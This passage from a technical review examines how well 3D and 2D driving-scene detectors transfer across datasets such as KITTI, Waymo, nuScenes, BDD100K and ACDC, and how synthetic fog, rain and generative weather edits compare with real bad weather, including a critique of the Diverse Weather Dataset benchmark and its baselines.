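| KITTI to Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.1 | 78.2 | 48.7 | 67.0 | 82.5 |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 13.3 | 33.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 13.4 | 63.9 | 35.6 | 58.7 | 82.5 |

An even simpler correction, adding the average size difference to every predicted box, was unreliable. It lowered the AP to 3.9 for a detector trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. The detector already shrinks its boxes a little for smaller cars, so the full correction overshoots.

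Later work has confirmed the diagnosis, but the problem remains. Zhang and colleagues tested three newer detectors, including a transformer, and all of them did much worse on a dataset they weren't trained on. The detector that did best when trained and tested on KITTI fell from 91.2 to 25.1 when trained on Waymo instead, and width was by far its least accurate dimension. Size doesn't explain everything, however. Waymo and nuScenes cars differ by only 3 to 8% in each dimension, yet a Waymo-trained detector had an AP of 24.5 on nuScenes, against 41.3 for one trained on nuScenes. The sensor is a more likely cause here, since a car contains 530 laser points on average in Waymo and 108 in nuScenes, according to *MDT3D* (2023).

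Zhang and colleagues also examined ST3D, a method in which a detector labels the target data itself and then trains on those labels. Its AP on nearby KITTI cars varied between 50.9 and 67.3 depending on when training stopped. Earlier work had picked the best moment using the target's labels, which the method is supposed to do without. The adapted detector also got worse on Waymo, so ST3D had in effect fitted it to KITTI's German data without making it more general. Adding camera images didn't help with the transfer either. A detector using both lidar and images was about as good as the lidar-only version on nuScenes and much worse on KITTI, whose images have a different shape and look.

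Cameras alone have the same trouble with size, and for them a wrong size also means a wrong distance. A simple camera model gives

distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

so a detector that assumes nuScenes's average car height of 1.73 metres for a KITTI car of 1.53 metres places it 13% too far away, or almost 4 metres too far at a distance of 30. *Towards Model Generalization for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2022) reports an AP of 0.6 for a camera-only detector moved from nuScenes to KITTI. With the true heights filled in, the AP was 9.8, and with all three true dimensions 10.3, about as good as a detector trained on KITTI.

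### A checklist for a second dataset

1. Map the classes. BDD100K has boxes for traffic lights and signs and ACDC has none, so a detector trained on BDD100K can compete only on the other eight classes. The tester has to rescore it on BDD100K with the same eight, or the two means will cover different things. Classes with similar names need a look at the boxes. KITTI's "cyclist" is 1.8 metres long on average in *MDT3D*'s statistics, so its box must include the bicycle, while BDD100K labels rider and bicycle separately. Seen from the side, a rider's box 0.8 metres wide and 1.5 high covers 39% of a cyclist's box 1.8 wide and 1.7 high. A perfect detection would count as a false alarm, unless the tester first merges each rider with the bicycle underneath.

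2. Match object sizes. For 3D boxes this means comparing the average dimensions and scoring at a loose IoU threshold as well as the usual one. If the gap closes at the loose threshold, the detector is finding the objects and misjudging their extent. For 2D images the tester should compare the typical height of cars in pixels, after whatever resizing the network applies, and rescale the target images if the heights differ much. Resolution is no small matter. Künzel and colleagues trained the same SegFormer on Cityscapes at half and at full resolution, and it scored 50.7 and 59.3 on ACDC's hard images. That difference is nearly as large as the 11.6 points that the extended *ACDC* paper finds between clear and hard images for its own SegFormer.

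3. Test a clear-weather subset of the target before anything else, and measure the relative drop from there. ACDC has public labels for 1,003 clear images, and a model that never trained on ACDC can use all of them. If the clear score is already far below the score at home, a few labelled images may show whether the cause is a shift that training can fix. With 100 labelled hard images, DeepLabv2 reached 47.1 on ACDC, more than half of the way from the 38.0 of the Cityscapes version to the 55.3 that 1,600 labels gave.

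4. Use paired images where they exist. Scoring a model on both halves of the same pairs keeps the streets constant, which no random clear subset does. Fixed things such as road, pavement and buildings suit this comparison best. For cars and people, the tester should check that the two halves contain similar numbers and sizes, and in ACDC's case remember the windscreen. BDD100K has no planned pairs, but the phones logged their position, so a tester could search its dry and rainy recordings for stretches of the same road.

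## Adding weather to clear images

Photographs of the same street in good and bad weather are rare, and even in ACDC's pairs the traffic differs. A tester can get closer to a controlled comparison by changing only the weather in a clear image. The existing labels still apply, and the two versions suit the pair-by-pair contrastive tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe. The tester can also choose how strong the change is and produce thousands of foggy images.

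The easiest way to alter a clear image is with a simple image operation such as blur. Rendering uses a physical model of how fog or rain changes the light that reaches the camera, and generative editing uses an image generator to repaint the image.

### Generic corruptions

In 2019, *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* took 15 corruptions from a benchmark for image classifiers and applied them to three detection datasets. The version made from the Cityscapes validation images is Cityscapes-C. Its corruptions fall into four groups:

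- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five strengths, so a detector has to run on 75 altered copies of the dataset. The main score is the mean performance under corruption:

mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

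where P(c, s) is the detector's AP on images with corruption c at strength s. Dividing mPC by the AP on clean images gives the share of performance that remains, which is one minus the relative drop.

The score of a Faster R-CNN trained on ordinary Cityscapes images fell from an AP of 36.4 to an mPC of 12.2, a drop of about two thirds. The same type of detector lost half its score on COCO. Cityscapes has many small objects, which probably explains much of the difference.

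The COCO results also suggest that a detector's robustness depends more on its backbone than on its later layers. Replacing the backbone with a much larger one raised the clean score by 5.0 points and the corrupted score by 5.2. A more elaborate second half of the network (Cascade Mask R-CNN) raised the clean score by 4.9 points but the corrupted score by only 2.5. Once the backbone has lost information, the later layers can't recover it. *Robust Onion* later found the same pattern in open-vocabulary detectors.

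Users of the benchmark may not train on its 15 test corruptions, though they often overlook this rule. Four other corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, are available for tuning. A detector trained on artificial snow may do well on the snow test only because it has learned what the software's snowflakes look like.

The visible change a corruption makes to an image poorly predicts how much it harms detection. Fog and brightness changes alter nearly every pixel but preserve local structure, so detectors still perform fairly well. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels but severely degrades detection. On Pascal VOC images, detectors were slightly more robust to corruptions that changed pixel values more.

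Cityscapes-C is a limited test of weather. Only 20 of its 75 scores come from the weather group, so a detector can improve its mPC by resisting noise and JPEG compression alone. The strengths have no physical unit, so fog at strength 3 doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres. The software also adds haze regardless of distance, whereas real fog hides distant objects first.

### Fog from a physical equation

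Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made fog depend on distance. They added it to Cityscapes images to create Foggy Cityscapes, using the standard optical model for daytime fog:

I = J t + A (1 − t), with t = exp(−β d)

Here J is the colour of a pixel in the clear image, A the colour of the fog, and I the resulting foggy pixel. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera from a distance of d metres, and β sets the density of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, or about 3/β.

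With β = 0.02, visibility is about 150 metres. At 50 metres, t is exp(−1), so 37% of the object's light remains. At 100 metres, t is exp(−2), and 14% remains. Suppose a pedestrian's dark coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, the wall behind has 120, and the fog has 200. At 50 metres, the coat becomes 0.37 × 40 + 0.63 × 200 = 141 and the wall becomes 171. The contrast between them shrinks from 80 to 30 at 50 metres and to 11 at 100 metres.

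*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* tested its Cityscapes-trained Faster R-CNN on three densities of this fog. The model had an AP of 36.4 on the clear images.

| β | Visibility | Light left at 50 m | Light left at 100 m | AP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% | 61% | 30.2 | 17% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% | 37% | 25.1 | 31% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% | 14% | 18.7 | 49% |

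A curve like this is more useful than a single fog score because a tester can read off roughly how thick the fog can get before the detector falls below a requirement. The tester should report β with the visibility, since there are two conventions for defining visibility. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) defines it as 3.912/β, the distance at which 2% of the light remains. Under this definition, the fog in the bottom row has a visibility of 196 metres.

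The equation needs the distance of every pixel, but Cityscapes provides only rough estimates from its stereo camera, with large holes. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each image into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to the distances in each patch. Where a patch had too few valid distances, they used the surface of a nearby patch with a similar colour. *SynFog* (2024), which introduces a fully simulated fog dataset, points to remaining holes and sudden jumps in the fog of Foggy Cityscapes. Foggy Cityscapes-DBF, a later version described in *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019), uses the outlines of labelled objects to keep the fog from bleeding across their edges.

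Adding fog to sunny images also produces unrealistic scenes, and most Cityscapes images have bright skies and sharp shadows. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore kept only overcast images in which their software had correctly taken the fog's colour from the sky. Of the 3,475 finely labelled images, 550 met both conditions. The equation also assumes that light is uniform across the scene, so it doesn't work at night, when each street lamp and headlight makes its own glow in the fog.

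Labels for rendered fog come from the clear image, so they include objects that nobody could see in the foggy one. This is the opposite of the label problem in BDD100K's night images. With β = 0.06, the densest fog in Foggy Cityscapes, the contrast between a pedestrian's coat and the wall behind it at 100 metres falls from 80 brightness levels to 0.2, less than the smallest step an ordinary image can store. The pedestrian is still labelled, so the detector loses points for missing them. A tester can use the distance map to mark objects beyond the visibility limit as ignore regions, or score near and far objects separately. Sakaridis and colleagues found that training on foggy images improved segmentation most beyond 50 metres.

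### Rain, puddles and glare

Rain is harder to render than fog because it changes an image in several ways at once. *A-BDD* (2024), which introduces an altered version of part of BDD100K, treats these effects separately. Its software estimates a distance map for each image with a neural network and combines it with the segmentation labels, so that reflections appear on the road and not on the cars. The dataset has seven groups, each at five strengths:

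- Overcast sky
- Dense fog
- Sun glare with shadows
- Rain streaks
- Wet street, with drops on the lens at the two highest strengths
- Puddles
- A combination of overcast sky, streaks, wet street, lens drops and fog

All 35 versions start from the same images. If a detector loses 2 points with rain streaks and 9 with a wet street, reflections from the street are its main weakness in rendered rain. Researchers can't separate the two effects in photographs of real rain, because streets are wet whenever it rains.

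A-BDD is based only on daytime images in fair weather, excluding those with wrong tags, poor focus or reflections on the windscreen. Its methods aren't designed for night images, so it has no rainy nights, the condition furthest from clear days in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference*. Some other collections include rendered rain at night, such as the Diverse Weather Dataset, a benchmark built partly from BDD100K. The researchers set the strength of A-BDD's effects by eye, so its level 4 rain has no equivalent in millimetres per hour.

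The A-BDD paper checks the realism of its images with a classifier trained on real bad-weather photographs from the internet. The classifier often recognised the intended weather, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A grey sky may be enough for a classifier to recognise bad weather, whereas a detector has to find a cyclist behind a drop of water.

### Generative editing

Image generators can now edit a photograph to follow an instruction such as "make it snow heavily". Many are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step, guided by text and, for editing, by the original picture. They have learned from real photographs how snow changes the look of roofs, parked cars and daylight, so no one has to write equations for these effects. But the generator redraws the whole picture and may alter or remove objects.

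Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*. They used two rule-based software libraries and four generative models to add fog, rain, snow or night to each of 40 clear images from ACDC. Three vision-language models then judged whether each result looked real and still showed the same scene.

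| Method | Accepted, all conditions | Accepted, night only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus (generative) | 95% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (generative) | 90% | 96% |
| Flux Kontext (generative) | 63% | 18% |
| imgaug (rule-based) | 26% | 16% |

The rule-based libraries did reasonably well only for fog, at 62% and 64%. When the judges rejected an image from imgaug, it was almost always because it looked fake. Two thirds of the rejections for Qwen, or about 3% of all judgements of its images, were only because the scene had changed. Such changes are a problem for a detection test, because if the edit erases a pedestrian, the old label makes a correct output count as a miss.

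Ruck and colleagues report that the best edits match the acceptance rates of real photographs, which were 92% for snow and 93% for rain. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the edited images also had to preserve an original scene, which makes them harder to accept, but they may show heavier weather than a typical photograph, which would make them easier to accept. The judges also disagreed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99% of the real images but only 44% of the altered ones, while the other two judges accepted more than 70% of the altered ones.

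A second measure compared features that neural networks extract from the images. The generative methods scored better on it too, but it placed all the artificial night images far from real ones. Ruck and colleagues think the measure is at fault. Detectors also use extracted features, though, so the distance may matter for a test even if the pictures look convincing. Ruck and colleagues ran no detector, so their results don't show whether it does.

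*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes image-editing software designed to keep the original pixel labels valid. The software copies internal features from a reconstruction of the original image into the edited one, and an additional network, ControlNet, ties the result to the label map. Two filters then remove faulty edits. One compares the image with the text description, and the other runs a separate segmentation network and discards pixels where its error is more than double or less than half the average for that class on real images.

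The second filter removes pixels with unusually large errors. These may be faulty edits, but they may also be places where the artificial weather makes recognition hard, which is what the test should measure. Yin and colleagues set the limit loosely to avoid removing too many of the hard ones. The filter probably still removes some real failures, which makes the drop look smaller than it is.

Yin and colleagues' most useful safeguard was a control in which they scored the networks on images that had gone through the generator without any change of weather. On Pascal VOC photographs, the average mIoU of 13 networks was 84.4 on the originals, 83.2 on these reconstructions and 79.6 on the images with new weather. They call the effect of the reconstruction negligible, but it accounts for 1.2 of the 4.8 points lost, a quarter of the apparent weather effect. On COCO the share was about a tenth.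 Without this control, a tester would attribute the loss caused by the generator to the weather. Their method also did poorly on night images, where an older style-transfer collection came closer to real photographs.

Other recent work combines generation with rendering to keep more of the scene fixed:

- *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) blends each generated image with its original, which limits invented objects and other errors.
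- *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) uses a generator once, for the grey sky and wet surfaces of light rain, and then draws the streaks with a particle model. For heavy rain it adds denser streaks to the same picture, so the scene doesn't change between strengths.
- *AutoWeather4D* (2026) extends editing to driving videos and uses the geometry of the scene to hold the objects in place. It still has trouble with the spray from other cars and with keeping distant objects intact in heavy fog.

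### Does artificial weather predict real weather?

A tester usually wants to know which of several models will do best in real bad weather, and how much each will lose. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) addressed the first question. They scored many segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, using both the 15 corruptions at strength 3 and ACDC's real images, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the paired scores fall exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

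| Artificial condition | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that the other explains, is 58% for the overall mean, 75% for snow and 12% for fog. The weak result for fog makes sense because the corruption does not vary with distance. A close match with night was unlikely because the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The comparison would be worth repeating with Foggy Cityscapes, which the study did not include.

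Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to collect real images of such conditions, but their data support a weaker claim. They compared raw scores, and a network that is better at segmentation will tend to score higher on both tests even if it is no more robust. Comparing relative drops in score would be stricter. ACDC scores also include the effect of the new country and camera.

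*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* includes a check on real BDD100K images. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary images, on "stylised" copies in which software had replaced the textures with those of random paintings, and on both together. They did this once with Cityscapes and again with BDD100K's clear or daytime images.

| Training images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes-C (mPC) | Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.02 | BDD100K rain | BDD100K snow | BDD100K night |
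|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 18.7 | 27.6 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both ordinary and stylised images gave the best result in every bad condition, artificial or real, and the paper presents this as evidence that the two are connected. However, the gain is 41% on Cityscapes-C but only 5% on real night images and less than 3% in rain and snow. The detector trained only on stylised images beats the ordinary one on Cityscapes-C and in thick rendered fog, but does at least about 5 points worse in real rain, snow and darkness. This is partly because BDD100K's rain and snow are often mild, and in mild weather a detector's ordinary accuracy matters more than its robustness.

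Darkness shows the largest mismatch. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) tested four detectors on 100 images with seven artificial conditions. It increased the strength of each condition in steps of 2.5% and recorded the strength at which a detector's output first differed from its output on the clear image. A higher average strength means a more robust detector.

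| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Darkening | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 70% | 62% | 37% | 99% | 72% |
| YOLOv11s | 61% | 40% | 15% | 91% | 44% |
| YOLOv5s | 59% | 39% | 19% | 89% | 43% |
| Detectron2 | 54% | 40% | 13% | 89% | 40% |

Darkening hardly affected any of the detectors, whereas real night is the hardest condition for nearly every model in the earlier BDD100K and ACDC results. This is probably because software darkening lowers the brightness of a clean daytime photograph but doesn't add the grain, glare and motion blur of real night images. The paper has no real images for comparison, so its results can't show this problem.

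The method is attractive because it compares pairs of images and yields a threshold, but the thresholds need careful interpretation. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that Faster R-CNN becomes unsafe above 70% fog. This is the average failure point, so the detector fails on many images in lighter fog. The standard deviation is 18 points, so if the failure points follow a bell curve, the detector fails on about one image in six below 52% fog. A safety limit should be based on these early failures. Pettersen and Zhu also noticed sudden jumps in the detectors' confidence at certain strengths of rain and snow. All the detectors reacted at the same strengths, which suggests that the software that drew the weather caused the jumps.

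Training experiments give indirect evidence of how realistic artificial weather is, because learning from realistic images should help with real photographs. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a segmentation network further on 498 rendered foggy images, and its mIoU on 101 real foggy photographs rose from 34.9 to 37.8. With a cruder method of filling holes in the distance maps used to render the fog, the mIoU reached only 36.2. *A-BDD* reports gains on ACDC's real rain images, and *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* reports improvements in segmentation of 1.85% overall and 4.62% at night.

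Gupta and colleagues compared real and artificial weather directly. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on BDD100K images without bad weather, then added either real bad-weather images or artificial ones. The test images came from DAWN, a separate collection of photographs in severe weather. These are the mAP scores with their fuller set of standard image variations:

| Added to the training images | Fog | Rain | Snow |
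|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| Real bad weather from BDD100K | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| Rendered weather | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| Weather from a generative adversarial network | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| Style transfer | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 |

Real images were best for fog and snow, but in rain they lowered the score by 3 points, while style transfer raised it slightly. BDD100K's vague rain tags may be responsible, since training on photographs of damp roads does little to prepare a model for the downpours in DAWN. The fog comparison is also uneven, because BDD100K has only 143 foggy images with public labels, while Gupta and colleagues could create around a thousand artificial ones. Most differences are about a point, and each row is a single training run, so the table doesn't establish a ranking of the methods.

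Simple image changes can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that generated images correctly predicted an improvement in accuracy on chest X-rays from a different scanner. Changes to contrast, brightness and sharpness had missed this improvement.

### Choosing a method

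Generic corruptions suit quick, frequent comparisons, such as after each retraining of the same detector. They also fairly test how a detector handles faults that they imitate closely, such as a defocused lens or heavy image compression. Testers should look at the scores for single corruptions, because the mean can hide a very low score under motion blur. None of these scores can replace a test at night.

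For daytime fog, the physical equation is the best choice if good distance maps exist. It lets testers add fog of any density to the same scene, with a known visibility each time. It can't show how a detector copes with patchy fog, fog lights or a wet windscreen. For rain, A-BDD's separate effects help testers find the cause of a weakness, but the overall drop in performance shouldn't be used to predict the drop in real rain.

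Generative editing is worth the extra work when the whole scene has to change, such as when adding snow to the ground or turning day into night. The tester should score unedited reconstructions as a control and inspect a random sample of edits for lost or invented objects. Even if a sample of 100 edits contains no such errors, the true rate may be as high as 3%. To support a claim about rare failures, such as missed pedestrians in 1% of images, the tester has to check every edit that produces a miss.

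A tester can use ACDC to check any of these methods, for example by adding fog to its labelled clear images and scoring the detector on the clear originals, the altered copies and the real foggy photographs of the same streets. If recall for cars is 80% on the clear images, 70% with artificial fog and 55% in real fog, the artificial fog reproduces 10 of the 25 points lost, and the tester shouldn't use it to predict the size of the drop elsewhere. Traffic and camera position also differ between the clear and foggy photographs, so a small difference between the artificial and real results doesn't prove that the artificial fog is wrong.

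## Weather benchmarks assembled from BDD100K

Researchers usually compare BDD100K-trained detectors in bad weather on the Diverse Weather Dataset, which Wu and Deng (2022) presented in *Single-Domain Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene via Cyclic-Disentangled Self-Distillation*. A detector trains only on daytime images without rain, snow or fog, then runs on clear nights, rain at dusk, rain at night and fog by day. The score is mAP50 over seven classes (bus, bicycle, car, motorcycle, person, rider and truck), and papers usually rank methods by the unweighted mean over the four test conditions.

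### Where the images come from

| Condition | Images | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 19,395 for training, 8,313 for testing | BDD100K photographs |
| Clear night | 26,158 | BDD100K photographs |
| Rain at dusk | 3,501 | BDD100K photographs, altered by software |
| Rain at night | 2,494 | BDD100K photographs, altered by software |
| Fog by day | 3,775 | Foggy Cityscapes and real photographs from another collection |

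Some of these counts can be traced to BDD100K's tags. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference* lists 22,884 training and 3,274 validation images tagged both "clear" and "night", which add up to exactly 26,158. The daytime set has 27,708 images, which is exactly the total of BDD100K's daytime images tagged "clear" (14,218), "partly cloudy" (4,900) and "overcast" (8,590). An exact match is very unlikely to be chance, so nearly half of the images that papers call "daytime clear" or "daytime sunny" show clouds.

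The two rain sets are a year older than the benchmark. *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement for Domain-Invariant Object Detection* (2021) selected rainy BDD100K images and rendered them "to enlarge the gap" to the daytime images. The night rain set has the same number of images as BDD100K has tagged both "rainy" and "night" (2,208 for training and 286 for validation), so its makers probably started from real rainy nights and made them look worse. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as synthesised from clear nights, but the matching counts make that doubtful.

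Only 383 labelled BDD100K images are tagged both "rainy" and "dawn or dusk", so at least 3,118 of the 3,501 images in the dusk set must have come from images without both tags. Lee and colleagues describe the set as generated from dawn and dusk images in general, and BDD100K has enough of those, with 5,805 publicly labelled. If the set was made that way, most of its rain is artificial.

Lee and colleagues trace the fog set to Foggy Cityscapes, whose streets are mostly German, and to AdverseWeather, a collection of real photographs. A drop from the daytime score to the fog score therefore includes the effect of a different country and different cameras. Such a change accounted for about half of DeepLabv2's loss between Cityscapes and ACDC. The fog set is also missing some labels, and in one scene Lee and colleagues' detector found bicycles that had no boxes, which would count as false alarms.

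Clear nights make up 73% of the 35,928 hard images but count for only a quarter of the mean score, while the two altered rain sets count for half. The benchmark has no snow, although BDD100K has thousands of snowy images, and Wu and Deng suggest adding it.

The way the benchmark pools BDD100K's official training and validation images sets two traps:

- A detector that someone else trained on the official BDD100K training set has already seen 87% of the clear-night test images and 89% of the rainy-night originals. Its scores on the benchmark would be far too high.
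- The daytime pool includes 3,441 official validation images, and a 70/30 split put about 70% of the pool into training. A detector trained for this benchmark has therefore probably trained on some of the images in BDD100K's own validation set.

If the split was random, it may also have put images from the same ride in both the training and test sets. That would raise the daytime score a little and make every drop from it look larger.

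### Four years of progress, mostly from pretraining

The table below compares models ranging from an ordinary Faster R-CNN to the best model of late 2026. UFR, from *Unbiased Faster R-CNN for Single-source Domain Generalized Object Detection* (2024), alters the training images and trains the network to attend to the same regions in the original and altered copies. Cauvis, from *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), adds small trainable parts to DINOv2, a large image network that Meta pretrained without labels. All the scores come from *GIFT* (2026), which also adapts DINOv2.

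| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog by day | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 56.2 | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| UFR | 58.6 | 40.8 | 33.2 | 19.2 | 39.6 | 33.2 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 71.2 | 59.5 | 60.8 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| Cauvis | 73.7 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 47.6 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
| GIFT | 76.0 | 63.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 58.3 | 59.4 |

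"Frozen" means that the DINOv2 backbone kept the weights Meta released, and only the detection layers on top were trained on the daytime images. In the last three rows, those layers are derived from DETR.

GIFT tries to adapt the backbone without spoiling what it already knows. It leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction to the attention layers of the last 16 of DINOv2's 24 blocks. The correction is built from Householder reflections,

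H = I − 2vvᵀ

where v is a vector of length 1 that training adjusts. Multiplying by H mirrors a vector in the plane perpendicular to v. With v = (1, 0), for example, the vector (3, 4) becomes (−3, 4). Its length is still 5, and the angle between any two vectors also stays the same. If R is the product of six such reflections and W a frozen weight matrix, then RW has the same lengths and angles as W. The new weights are

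W_new = W + μ g ⊙ (RW − W) + λSW

where g controls how much of the change each output channel takes up, S rescales the channels, and μ and λ are two more learned numbers. The result no longer preserves the lengths and angles exactly, as the paper acknowledges. The reflections alone raise the mean from 54.1 to 58.6, the rescaling alone to 56.9, and both together to 59.4. All of this takes 0.52 million trainable parameters, against 2.76 million for LoRA, a common way to adapt large networks, which reaches 54.9.

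The mean rises by 31.5 points from Faster R-CNN to GIFT, and the frozen DINOv2 backbone accounts for 26.2 of them, or 83%. The change of detection layers matters little, since with Faster R-CNN's own layers the means are 52.1 for the frozen backbone and 57.0 for GIFT, and the share is again 83%. SoMA, another method for adapting DINOv2, averages 54.3 with the DETR-type layers, hardly more than the frozen backbone with the same layers. The backbone's gain can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because DINOv2 is also much larger than the ResNet-101 in the first row and has a different design, and no experiment in *GIFT* separates these causes.

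GIFT improves the detector on nearly everything, by day and by night, but most of the robustness was there before GIFT training. Faster R-CNN keeps 50% of its daytime score in the four hard conditions, the frozen DINOv2 detector 76% and GIFT 78%. On Cityscapes-C, the corrupted copies of Cityscapes, they keep 36%, 67% and 69% respectively. On clear nights the frozen detector loses 16% of its daytime score and GIFT 17%.

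Percentage gains in these papers can also be misleading. *GIFT* claims a gain of "+2.9%" over the previous best method, which means 2.9 points with Faster R-CNN's layers (57.0 against 54.1). The gap between the best version of each method is 1.9 points. The Cauvis paper reports a 249% improvement over UFR on rainy nights, but the score rose from 19.2 to about 48, or roughly 150%.

### What DINOv2 had already seen

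The benchmark's four "unseen" conditions are absent from the detector's training on BDD100K, but the DINOv2 backbone may have been pretrained on images of them. *DINOv2: Learning Robust Visual Features without Supervision* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes a pretraining set of 142 million images. The team searched more than a billion web images for pictures that resembled those in well-known datasets, including the training images of Cityscapes and KITTI. They also directly added about 1.4 million pictures from Mapillary Street-Level Sequences, which covers cities around the world in different seasons, weather and light.

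BDD100K is not on their list. The backbone also trained without boxes or class names, so it did not memorise the test labels. But it had seen many streets, very probably including wet and dark ones. Oquab and colleagues removed near-copies of the test images in their own benchmarks, which did not include BDD100K, so copies of its frames on the web could have entered the training data. Nothing suggests that this happened often enough to matter.

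*GIFT*'s results for other frozen backbones show how much the choice of pretraining can matter. The backbone of SAM, a model that Meta trained to outline objects, scores 69.7 by day, only 1.5 points below DINOv2. On rainy nights the gap grows to about 14 points, with SAM's backbone at 28.8 and DINOv2 at 42.6. One possible reason is that DINOv2's pretraining included street images, but the training methods also differ. A fair check would compare two copies of the same network, pretrained in the same way with and without street scenes.

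Pretraining the backbone on many night images weakens the claim that a method learned to handle rain and darkness from clear days alone. It does not make the detector worse for a car, and developers who want the detector to work at night should welcome such pretraining.

### One baseline, several scores

The baseline for measuring progress on this benchmark varies between papers. Three papers report a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, trained only on the daytime images.

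| Paper | Clear day | Clear night | Rain at dusk | Rain at night | Fog by day | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFR paper, repeated in *GIFT* | 56.2 | 35.8 | 28.0 | 14.2 | 33.5 | 27.9 |
| *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, main comparison | 50.2 | 31.2 | 26.0 | 12.1 | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| *Let Synthetic Data Shine*, results by class | – | 33.5 | 26.6 | 14.5 | 31.9 | 26.6 |
| *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement* | – | – | 28.3 | 16.3 | – | – |

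*Let Synthetic Data Shine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) thus has two scores for the same detector on clear nights, 31.2 and 33.5. Its own method averages 34.7, which is 9.4 points above its lower baseline but 6.8 above the baseline in *GIFT*.

The training settings differ enough to explain the gap. The baseline in the UFR paper was trained for 80,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, while Li and colleagues trained theirs for 36,000 steps at 0.01 with twice as many images per step. Wu and Deng note on their code page that the released version of their detector, unlike the version in their paper, uses a feature pyramid, which combines coarse and fine image features and usually helps with small objects. Anyone who ran the code and copied other scores from the paper was comparing two different networks. The relative drop is 50% for both the baseline in the UFR paper and the lower baseline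 of Li and colleagues, so the results differ in the detector's overall accuracy but hardly at all in its robustness.

Motorcycles add further noise to the night-time results. In the class-by-class results of Li and colleagues, Wu and Deng's method beats Faster R-CNN on rainy nights by 2.1 points of mean AP, 16.6 to 14.5. Motorcycles account for 1.3 of those points, because the mean covers only seven classes and the method's AP for motorcycles is 9.8, against 0.4 for Faster R-CNN. Other methods also tend to score either below 3 or around 10 on motorcycles.

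An old way of calculating AP could produce such a jump. It averages the best precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the detector's most confident motorcycle box is correct, precision at a recall of 0 is 1, and AP is at least 1/11, or 9.1%, even if the detector misses nearly all the other motorcycles. Pascal VOC 2007 used this method, and Wu and Deng's code handles the images as a VOC 2007 dataset, so the method plausibly explains the jump, though the papers don't confirm it. A tester can avoid the problem by reporting the number of motorcycles next to the score, and the mean AP with and without the motorcycle class.

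The test images also vary between papers. Most use the 26,158 clear-night images. Lee and colleagues study detectors that learn from several conditions at once, so they list 7,756 night images for training as well as 27,961 for testing. BDD100K's training set has 27,971 night images in all weathers, only ten more than their test set, so theirs probably includes rain and snow. *GIFT* gives 18,205 daytime training images where others give 19,395. It also lists the sizes of the four hard sets in reverse order, which makes its fog set seem to have 26,158 images. The reversed order is surely a slip in the text, but a reader can't tell whether the lower daytime count is an error or a real difference in training data.

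### Choosing settings on the test images

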